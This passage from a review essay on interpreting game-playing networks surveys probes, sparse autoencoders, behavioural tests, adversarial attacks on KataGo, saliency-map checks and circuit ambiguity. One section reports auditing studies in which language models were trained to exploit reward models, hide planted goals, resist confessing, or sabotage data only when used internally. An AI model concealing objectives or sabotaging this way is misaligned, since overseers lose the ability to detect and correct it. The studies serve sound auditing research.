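Many of the features reflected dull properties of the text, such as a particular character in the game record. Among the more interesting ones, one detected a rook attacking a queen wherever the two pieces stood, and another detected moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. The autoencoder found these features without labels for rooks, queens or pins. But the researchers could recognise them only because chess players already have words for them, and they admit that both scores depend on their own preconceptions. A feature for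 an idea outside the answer key adds to neither score, however important it is to the network.

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trains autoencoders on pairs of lines of play, which brings the approach closer to that of Schut and colleagues. Features that distinguish the two lines are candidate reasons for a plan. The evaluation is mostly qualitative, with some checks against spurious correlations, so it shows that the combination can work, but not how reliable it is.

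More recent work uses the features without naming them. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether Othello-GPT's activations can show that a player has just made an illegal move. They measured how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compared this with the usual shift at the same stage of 2,000 legal games. From an illegal move onwards, the shifts tend to be smaller than usual. Their detector compares the four moves from a given point with the four before it, and it requires no examples of illegal play.

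The score for such a detector is the chance that it ranks a random violation above a random legal move, so guessing gives 0.50. Cao and colleagues' detector scored about 0.68 on the raw activations. They then ran it on the features of eight kinds of autoencoder. Several gave higher scores, and the best, a gated autoencoder, gave about 0.75. This is a real improvement, but the distributions for legal and illegal moves still overlap a good deal, and picking the best of eight somewhat inflates the result. The detector also uses all the features at once, so its success doesn't mean that any single feature represents illegality.

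Autoencoders have also missed concepts that a network certainly has. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 research report by Robert Huben and others in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The earlier probes and edits had shown that this network encodes the board and uses it. So if a feature is missing from an autoencoder's list, that is poor evidence that the network lacks the concept.

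### Random networks and random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic test of how well short descriptions match features rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a feature that looks meaningful is not by itself evidence of anything the network has learned.

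The likely reason is that the input already has structure, and random mixing preserves some of it. A feature that responds to one word, or to one character in a game record, can come straight from the text. Defenders of autoencoders can reply that this discredits these easy features more than the ones a model has to compute. For example, a list of moves doesn't state that there is a knight on f3, so a model has to track the game to represent that. Karvonen's probes read the board far more accurately from the trained chess model than from one with random weights. This reply applies only to features that somebody has checked in this way, and a concept with no name is hard to check because there are no labels to score it against.

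The features an autoencoder learns can also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only around 30 per cent of the features matched between runs. The knight and bishop example suggests why: one run may learn a feature for each piece and another a feature for the pair, and both reconstruct the activations well.

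Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. That position is sensible and may be enough for detecting illegal moves, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to report which concepts a policy has. The auditor could keep only the features that recur across runs, but would then lose rare ones. Schut and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it solves a convex problem, where a random start cannot lead to a bad local solution. Its results depend instead on which positions and worse lines of play the researchers give it.

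### When does a direction become a concept?

Even if all the checks succeed and a researcher has a stable direction that the policy demonstrably uses, that direction is still a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, because the words come from existing ideas. A new concept may need a new word, and their method supplies no description.

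The researchers' own attempts to describe the concepts show the difficulty. In one prototype, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press on against Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The researchers label the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board. They warn that this label oversimplifies, and it surely does, since many bad plans also move pieces across the board.

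The researchers also tried to relate the new directions to known concepts by fitting a graph of the links between them. The concept behind the bishop move to g5 was linked to White's space and to recapturing material. These links give a rough idea of what the concept involves, but a player who knew only "space" and "recapture" would not think of provoking a pawn to h6, and the researchers concede that it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

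Perhaps naming a concept matters less than being able to recognise and use it. Chess players learned to use outposts and weak squares from examples, and a good label mostly helps people recall the examples. On this view, a direction becomes a concept for people when they can recognise new cases of it and act on them correctly. The grandmaster study tested whether players could act correctly. On the concept that includes the g5 move, one player improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, which is weak evidence that people can learn to use such a concept.

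The study did not test whether players could recognize when a concept applies, because every puzzle in the final round was an example of a concept the player had just studied. An auditor would need that skill, since a concept that people can apply only after being told it is relevant doesn't help them predict what a policy will do in a new position. In a simple test, players could study the examples for one concept and then try to pick out its remaining puzzles from a mixture that includes puzzles for the other twelve concepts. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles, so the test wouldn't require access to AlphaZero.

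## What do tests of behaviour show that decoding misses?

Schut and colleagues judged what the grandmasters had learned by the moves they chose. Researchers can test a network in the same way, by building a situation in which the network's action shows whether its policy can apply a given concept. This kind of behavioural test needs no access to activations, and a network can't pass it by encoding a concept that it never acts on.

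### How to build a test

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues combined probes with behavioural tests to study an AlphaZero agent for the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the stones never move. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White by connecting the left and right edges. The agent, which another researcher had trained for an earlier study, played on a 9×9 board.

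The simplest of the nine concepts in the study is the bridge, a pair of stones that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected. Three larger patterns (the crescent, the trapezoid and the span) work in a similar way, and an edge pattern connects a stone to the side of the board. Two more concepts concern ladders, which are forced runs of moves. A bottleneck stops the attacker from breaking through, and an escape lets the attacker through. The last two concepts are reasons not to play in a cell. A dead cell can't affect the result, no matter who fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

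To test whether the agent can use a bridge, the researchers built positions as follows:

1. Put a black bridge at a random place on the board.
2. Connect its two stones to Black's edges, so that the bridge is the only gap in a winning chain.
3. Give White a chain that will win if it gets through the same gap.
4. Scatter enough other stones to make the position valid.

White then plays in one of the bridge's two cells. Black wins by playing in the other and loses otherwise. If 40 cells are empty, a random player will pass one test in 40, so luck can't explain a high pass rate over the 100 boards for each concept. Tests for dead and captured cells have no single right answer, so the researchers let the agent play out the game against itself and counted a failure if it filled the cell.

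### Behaviour before decodability

Lovering and colleagues ran these tests on 21 checkpoints of the agent. They also fitted linear probes to every layer, using 2,500 boards for each concept. To measure selectivity, they fitted more probes to boards whose cells they had rearranged by one fixed shuffle. A shuffled board holds the same information, but its patterns mean nothing in Hex, so shuffling is one way to design a control task for a board game.

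By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win, and probes could decode them. Probes decoded a pattern best from the final layers when it was already joined to the edges and would win at once, but from the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone in the middle of the board.

The agent's behaviour began to improve before the probes' scores did. The researchers counted improvement as starting at the checkpoint where a score had risen 5 per cent above its initial value. The behavioural and probe scores measure different things, so a 5 per cent rise may not mean the same amount of learning in both. It is safer to compare results within the behavioural tests, where the agent with search improved before the network alone.

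This order makes sense because the network is trained on the search's results. In the bridge test, White threatens to win almost immediately, so a short search can find the only defence without any concept of a bridge. For a while, then, the complete agent passes tests for concepts that probes can't yet find in its network. An inspector who used only probes at that stage would underestimate what the agent can do. Testing only the complete agent would make the network seem to have learned more than it has.

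Even before the network passed many tests, its output for the right move had begun to stand out from its outputs for other moves. The researchers wondered whether it was first learning which cells are neighbours, since the board's geometry isn't built into this network. They compared the first-layer weights for each cell and found that the weights for neighbouring cells became similar only after the network's behaviour had started to improve. So knowledge of the geometry doesn't explain the early signs of learning.

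The finished agent still made pointless moves in about 25 per cent of the dead-cell tests. Probes also scored lower on dead and captured cells than on the other concepts, so both methods suggest a weakness. But the agent is rewarded for winning, and a wasted move doesn't affect that reward if the game is already decided. The agent might fill a dead cell because it can't recognise one or because nothing in its training discouraged the move. A better test would use only positions in which a single wasted move loses the game.

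Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not test for a causal link between the encodings and the behaviour. For example, they did not check whether the agent misplays a bridge on the same boards where a probe fails to detect it. Establishing a causal link would require editing the encoding and repeating the behavioural test.

### Chess without familiar openings

A policy that has learned a concept, and not just the positions where it usually occurs, should be able to apply the concept in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests this on the searchless transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on standard chess. The test uses Chess960, whose shuffled starting positions make memorised openings useless.

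The researchers collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts, and had experts rated above 2200 label them. For standard chess, they used an existing collection of labelled positions. The table gives the accuracy of their best probe, a sparse linear one:

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess (%) | Fitted on standard chess, tested on Chess960 (%) | Fitted and tested on Chess960 (%) |
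|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

This probe's accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower on average in Chess960 than in standard chess. The paper's summary reports a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but no probe in its results lost as many as 12 points. Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 80–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent at layer 15. The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its later layers move away from human concepts.

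The probe scores are weak evidence for the first conclusion. A probe fitted to standard positions may rely on clues that hold only there, such as the squares where knights most often have outposts. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network encoded outposts the same way in both games. Probes fitted to Chess960 avoid this problem, but they were trained on fewer than 240 positions, so their low scores may only reflect a lack of data.

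The fall with depth could also have an explanation unrelated to human concepts. The linear probes read the activations at the place in the input that holds the network's chosen move. A probe for "advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns" could therefore do well in the early layers just by detecting that the move pushes one of those pawns. Later layers might keep less of that information. Probes on an untrained network would have shown how much the input contributes, but the paper doesn't report any.

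Evidence from play is more direct. The same paper puts the network at about 2750 Elo in standard chess and close to amateur level in Chess960, which suggests much of its skill depends on familiar positions. The two ratings don't show which concepts fail to carry over to Chess960. To find out, a researcher could give the network the 240 labelled positions and check whether it plays the knight to the outpost, or opens the file, as often as it does in similar standard positions.

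### The coin at the end of the level

A test can also separate two goals that call for the same actions in training. In CoinRun, a simple platform video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

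Performance on the training levels could not have shown whether the agent sought the coin or the right-hand wall, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there. A probe fitted on those levels could not separate "the coin is close" from "the end is close" either, because the two would have the same labels.

Even the test with a moved coin needs careful scoring. In *CoinRun (2023)*, an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The researchers suggest that the trained agent may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* reproduced the original failure and remedied it by training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, after which the agent went to coins anywhere.

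### What an expert notices

Somebody had to suspect the agent's goal before moving the coin. In chess, an expert can form such suspicions by reading a policy's games. Kramnik identified AlphaZero's early faults with material and king safety before he saw the probing results, and he described them in more detail than a probe could. The network at 32,000 training steps underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. At 128,000 steps, it would sometimes accept a sacrifice from the version at 64,000 steps, defend against the attack, and win with the extra material. A rising probe score for king safety shows that something about the concept has become easier to decode, but it doesn't show that the network has stopped launching unsound attacks.

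Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by having checkpoints play each other from ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, with 1,000 games for each set. The network at 64,000 training steps was 365 Elo stronger than the one at 32,000 in the tactical openings and 343 stronger in the positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. The differences between the two sets of openings are small. If tactics came first, one might also expect positional play to catch up in the second period, but it did not. The experiment gives Kramnik's impression little support, although positional openings lead to more draws, which makes gains in skill harder to see.

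Reading moves can also reveal differences between networks that look alike to a probe. After the first three moves of the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black can move a knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence) or a pawn to a6. McGrath and colleagues compared the network's move probabilities in four training runs that differed only in their random start:

| Black's reply | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | Run 4 (%) |
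|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 85.8 |

Two runs strongly prefer one reply and two strongly prefer the other. Neither preference is a mistake, because the two moves are about equally good according to chess theory. But concept scores developed similarly in the two runs that the team probed, so networks that would play different moves can have much the same list of decodable concepts.

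### A fault in superhuman Go programs

Experts can also miss a serious fault. Go players had used KataGo, the strongest public Go program, for practice and analysis since 2019. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program trained specifically to beat KataGo could do so.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left is captured. A group that encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, is normally safe for good.

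The attacking program, or adversary, was trained much like AlphaZero, but against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second adversary, which found a deeper fault. This adversary lets KataGo build a large group that loops round and connects to itself, slowly surrounds the loop, and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game, even a player with a few months' experience might have seen how to save the group.

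The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from its games and used it without a computer to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others have since used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after more training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)*, adversaries retrained against two later versions of KataGo also won more than half their games.

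| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move (visits) | Games the adversary won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| 2022, before the defence | 10 million | 72 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |

Some of these figures come from only 40 or 50 games, and each row after the second uses an adversary retrained for the defended program. The defences made the attack harder but did not remove the fault. More search also helped, but the original version still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human.

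### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Researchers have had more success in explaining how a Go network handles a simpler kind of capture, the ladder. The attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, leaving it one liberty after every move, until the group runs into the edge. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the chase is a mistake. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studied ladders in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, without its search.

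The study started with a behavioural test, 50 pairs of boards with and without a breaker. Without one, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7 per cent. With one, it gave 3.4 per cent. The network therefore distinguishes the two cases, but this doesn't show how. Du then ran the network on a board without a breaker and patched in activations from the matching board with one, measuring the effect as

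effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where each term is the log probability of continuing the ladder. Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9 per cent, enough to take the probability from 39.7 per cent down to about 5.6. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7 per cent.

Channel 118 seems to record something about the defender's stone rather than the ladder itself. When Du moved one stone so that there was no ladder, the channel hardly changed, although the network's choice of move changed completely. Other parts of the network must therefore detect the ladder. The test also covers only ladders of two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. A tester who tried only those two lengths would have overestimated the network's accuracy on ladders in general.

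### Did any inspection predict the cyclic fault?

Nobody seems to have predicted KataGo's fault by inspecting a network. Earlier in the year of the attack, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, fitted probes to two other Go networks, using 10,000 games with human comments. They could predict from the activations when a commentator would mention terms such as "atari", which means that a group has only one liberty left. KataGo fails to detect this danger in a looping group. Such groups are rare in normal games, so probes could predict "atari" well on average and still fail to reveal the fault.

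Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo only after the attack had shown them where to look. They built pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two. The loop is complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group are the same in both. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically between the two. The activations differed most clearly in two or three channels at layer 26, and training on looping groups had changed the same channels. This is a useful clue about where the fault lies, though the researchers did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo would then judge the loop correctly.

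Du notes that KataGo's input includes the number of liberties at each point, so a policy can go wrong even when a concept is explicitly present in its input. An expert player who commented on Du's post suspects that the problem has more to do with eyes. If the network adds up partial eyes by passing a count from stone to stone, the count may go round the loop several times, and the network will treat the group as permanently safe. Neither study tests this idea. The player also mentions that people had found positions in which Leela Zero fails to detect that a large group is in atari, so observing play had at least revealed a related weakness.

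### A pass does not show how

A policy can pass a behavioural test in a way its designer did not intend. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that in all their tests for connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and the agent has to interrupt it. A policy that had learned only to block such chains might pass without distinguishing a bridge from a trapezoid. They reply that the agent's results differed between concepts, which suggests that the patterns did matter, but the differences were modest.

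Failing a test also doesn't prove that the network never found the solution. Leela Chess Zero fails its forgotten puzzles even though an intermediate layer ranks the right move first.

Testers can rule out a particular shortcut by building positions where it gives the wrong move, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin. But they first have to think of the shortcut or train an adversary to find it. KataGo judges ordinary groups well enough to beat professionals, so it would have passed a test of whether groups are safe unless the test included a group that forms a loop.

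## How can an inspection be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

The designer of a behavioural test builds the position around a right answer, but nobody has such an answer for how a network chose its move. If an inspector reports that AlphaZero withdrew its queen for king safety, nobody can look up whether that is true, and a false explanation may sound just as convincing to a chess player. Many researchers, for example, relied on saliency maps before anyone checked whether the maps depended on the network at all.

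### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it supposedly matters to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and S is the network's score for an answer such as "bird". E is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. For the model S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, 0.5), so changing the first input affects the score six times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Other methods multiply the gradient by the input or compute the gradient differently. Guided BackProp, for example, discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. The resulting maps often look persuasive because the bright pixels trace the outline of the bird.

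*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those of GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp's maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Two other methods' maps still showed the outline of the bird in the test image, so anyone judging by brightness alone would have missed the change. But the signs, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, were scrambled almost immediately.

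In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. People who find such a map convincing may therefore be recognising the object in the picture and mistaking what they see for the reason behind the network's output.

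These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to the first study, used pictures containing two objects and trained one network to classify the first object and another to classify the second. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test by highlighting the object that determined the label. Because only that object matters, the correct map is roughly known. According to the reply, nobody knows the correct map for ordinary pictures.

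### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers had also used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari video games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found such maps cited as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

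The team tested three hypotheses of this kind and did not retest all 46. They changed the game and checked whether the maps changed as expected, and none of the three hypotheses held up. One concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the maps highlight it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But it faded when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right, so it depended on location and not only on the tunnel.

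The other two hypotheses concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player's character. The team altered the display, for example by freezing the score or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The saliency map correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent's play, but it showed almost nothing about how.

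Atrey and colleagues also tested observers' impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, they found no substantial relation between distance and saliency for any of the five enemies, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. Pálsson cites a similar result, in which people who used saliency maps to judge which concepts mattered to a network felt very confident but were right only 52 per cent of the time.

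### Saliency maps on a game board

Checks like these are easier in board games, because taking a piece off the board usually leaves a valid position. Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson trained an AlphaZero-like agent to play Breakthrough on a 5×6 board. In this game, each side starts with two rows of pawns and wins by getting one across the board. They applied seven saliency methods to the agent's value function. The agent then played against itself from each of 10,000 positions, with or without the piece that a method ranked highest or lowest for the player to move.

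This table covers positions that the network considered level. With nothing removed, the player to move won 51 per cent of them.

| Saliency method | Wins without the highest-ranked piece (%) | Wins without the lowest-ranked piece (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 31 | 46 |
| LIME | 34 | 55 |
| DeepLIFT | 35 | 45 |
| GradientShap | 36 | 54 |
| Shapley value sampling | 38 | 58 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 |
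| Gradient | 49 | 52 |

Most of the methods found pieces that matter, but the table has no row for removing a random piece, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from losing any piece at all. The plain gradient had passed the test on randomised networks, which means it depends on what the network learned, but it did badly at identifying which pieces matter.

Occlusion, which removes each piece in turn and records the change in the network's evaluation, did best here. It had an advantage because the test also removes a piece and then uses the same network to continue the game. In another test, Pálsson looked at the pawn that would win the game four half-moves later, and occlusion gave that pawn less importance than any other method did. LIME, which fits a small linear surrogate around one position, and Shapley value sampling gave it the most. The ranking of the methods therefore depends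 on which test is used.

### Networks with a known program inside

Researchers can test an inspection method on a network they built themselves, where they know the right answer. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. If the code counts how often each letter has appeared so far in a text, the researcher knows where the network stores the count, and an inspection method that fails to find it there is wrong.

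Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. The Tracr paper lists limits on how realistic they are and expects that nobody will ever compile a full language model. *InterpBench* (2024) narrows the gap with 85 transformers that learned to follow Tracr programs, plus one that learned a simplified version of the circuit GPT-2 is thought to use in sentences about Mary and John. The training works roughly as follows:

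1. Run the program and the network on the same two inputs.
2. Replace one variable in the program with its value from the second input.
3. Make the matching replacement in the component of the network that is supposed to hold this variable.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that its output agrees with the program's.

The training also pushes components outside the intended circuit to have no effect. Gradient descent produces the weights, as in an ordinary network, but the researcher knows what each component in the circuit is for.

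These networks are good for exposing bad methods, because a method that cannot find a circuit in such favourable conditions is unlikely to find one in AlphaZero. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on AlphaZero, because these networks were trained to keep each variable in its own component. Nothing in AlphaZero's training discourages the network from spreading king safety over many channels, mixing it with other concepts or computing it twice.

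### Models with a hidden objective

An answer key can also test a whole investigation, including the investigators' judgement. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a publicly released copy on which others can try their methods.

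One model and four teams are too few to show which methods work best, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations, and in others by training on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

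| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Fixing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Summaries from an automatic tester | 30.9 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

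The three best tools don't use activations. Tools that do helped somewhat on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker of the two kinds of secrecy training. On those models, five of these tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

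The behaviours were the same in both groups, so the results depend on how the researchers planted them. This is a strong reason for caution in applying the results to concepts that arose by themselves. The researchers had trained the model on 40,000 documents describing each behaviour, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, whereas AlphaZero learned its concepts without any such documents.

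The scoring is also generous, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. In a real system, an auditor who reported ten hidden objectives would not be much use if nine were imaginary. Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator overlooked, confused with noise or failed to turn into a correct guess, so testing a tool by itself can overstate its value.

A more recent game at Anthropic uses three models trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data. They generally do this only when the company uses them internally, so an auditor has to test them in that setting. However, the researchers did not train them to hide the sabotage.

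A chess version could come closer to inspecting AlphaZero. Researchers could train a network by self-play with a small secret bonus for keeping its knights, then give inspectors only the weights and ask what is unusual about the network. The preference would come from rewards, as AlphaZero's concepts did. But the researchers would still have planted a single preference, and the inspectors would know there was something to find.

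### Predictions made in advance

Inspectors can test their understanding of an existing network by predicting what it will do in new situations. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a form that can be proved false: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Some of the claims in their survey could hardly be proved false, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

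Registering a prediction means writing down the prediction and what would count as a failure before anyone runs the network on the new positions. Otherwise, the inspector can adjust the explanation after every surprise. Kramnik's account of AlphaZero's development is a partial example, since he gave it before he saw the fitted weights. But he was describing games he had already studied, and he did not predict particular moves.

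The predictions also need to be compared with a baseline. Suppose an account of AlphaZero's concepts correctly predicts its move in 620 of 1,000 positions, while guessing Stockfish's top-ranked move every time is correct in 600. If the two sets of predictions differ in only 100 positions, with the account right in 50 and Stockfish in 30, all the evidence that the account adds anything to the baseline comes from those 100 positions.

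Researchers can test an account's predictions on the real network without planting anything in it. The results show how well the account predicts the network's behavior only in the kinds of positions tested. An account of KataGo could correctly predict how it handles thousands of ordinary groups and still be wrong about groups that form loops. A correct prediction also can't show that the network works as described, because a different account might have led to the same prediction.

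### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation can pass the usual tests. They trained tiny networks on logic tasks such as exclusive-or, where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An even smaller network, made up for illustration, shows the difficulty. It has inputs a and b and computes four internal numbers:

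p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a)

score = p − 2q + r + s

The answer is yes if the score is above 0.5.

| a | b | p | q | r | s | p − 2q | r + s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One inspector deletes r and s, finds that every answer is still right, and reports that the network checks for at least one 1 and then rules out two 1s. Another deletes p and q, also finds every answer right, and reports that the network checks for a without b or b without a. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly, and each has two parts, so we can't choose between them by size.

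Labels can be ambiguous too. In the full network, p could stand for "at least one input is 1" if the inspector counts any value above 0.5 as a yes, or for "both inputs are 1" if the threshold is 1.5. Either label fits into a logical account that gives the right answer for all four input combinations.

Méloux and colleagues found this on a much larger scale. They tested every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three units each, and 85 computed exclusive-or perfectly. Each of those circuits had, on average, 536 consistent logical readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from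 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

One reply is that this needn't matter, because an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and note that Wu and colleagues defended their search method on similar grounds in the dispute over dormant pathways.

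In the made-up network, the reply works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, because either inspector can then predict every answer. If both inputs are 0.5, the score is 1 and the network answers yes, but r + s is 0, so the second account predicts no. If a is 2 and b is 0, the network again answers yes, but this time the first account is wrong. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations therefore has a reason to care which account is right. In this case, each account covers half of the computation.

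Stricter standards would reveal this problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Neither inspector could give such a reason, since the deleted half contributes to the score. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that any standard will always single out one explanation.

It is also possible that larger networks leave less room for alternatives. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one task to four, although it did not fall significantly after that. Later studies of language models suggest that the problem persists:

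- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but they were functionally interchangeable.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits for this and found that they were not interchangeable.
- *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that several circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour closely.
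- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

If the last result also holds for chess networks, explanations are least trustworthy for close decisions, which are often the ones people most want explained.

The level of detail also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent for a given task but overlapped heavily with those for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent.

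Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest group that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of one AlphaZero network may therefore not apply to a separately trained one that plays just as well.

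### When a search finds nothing

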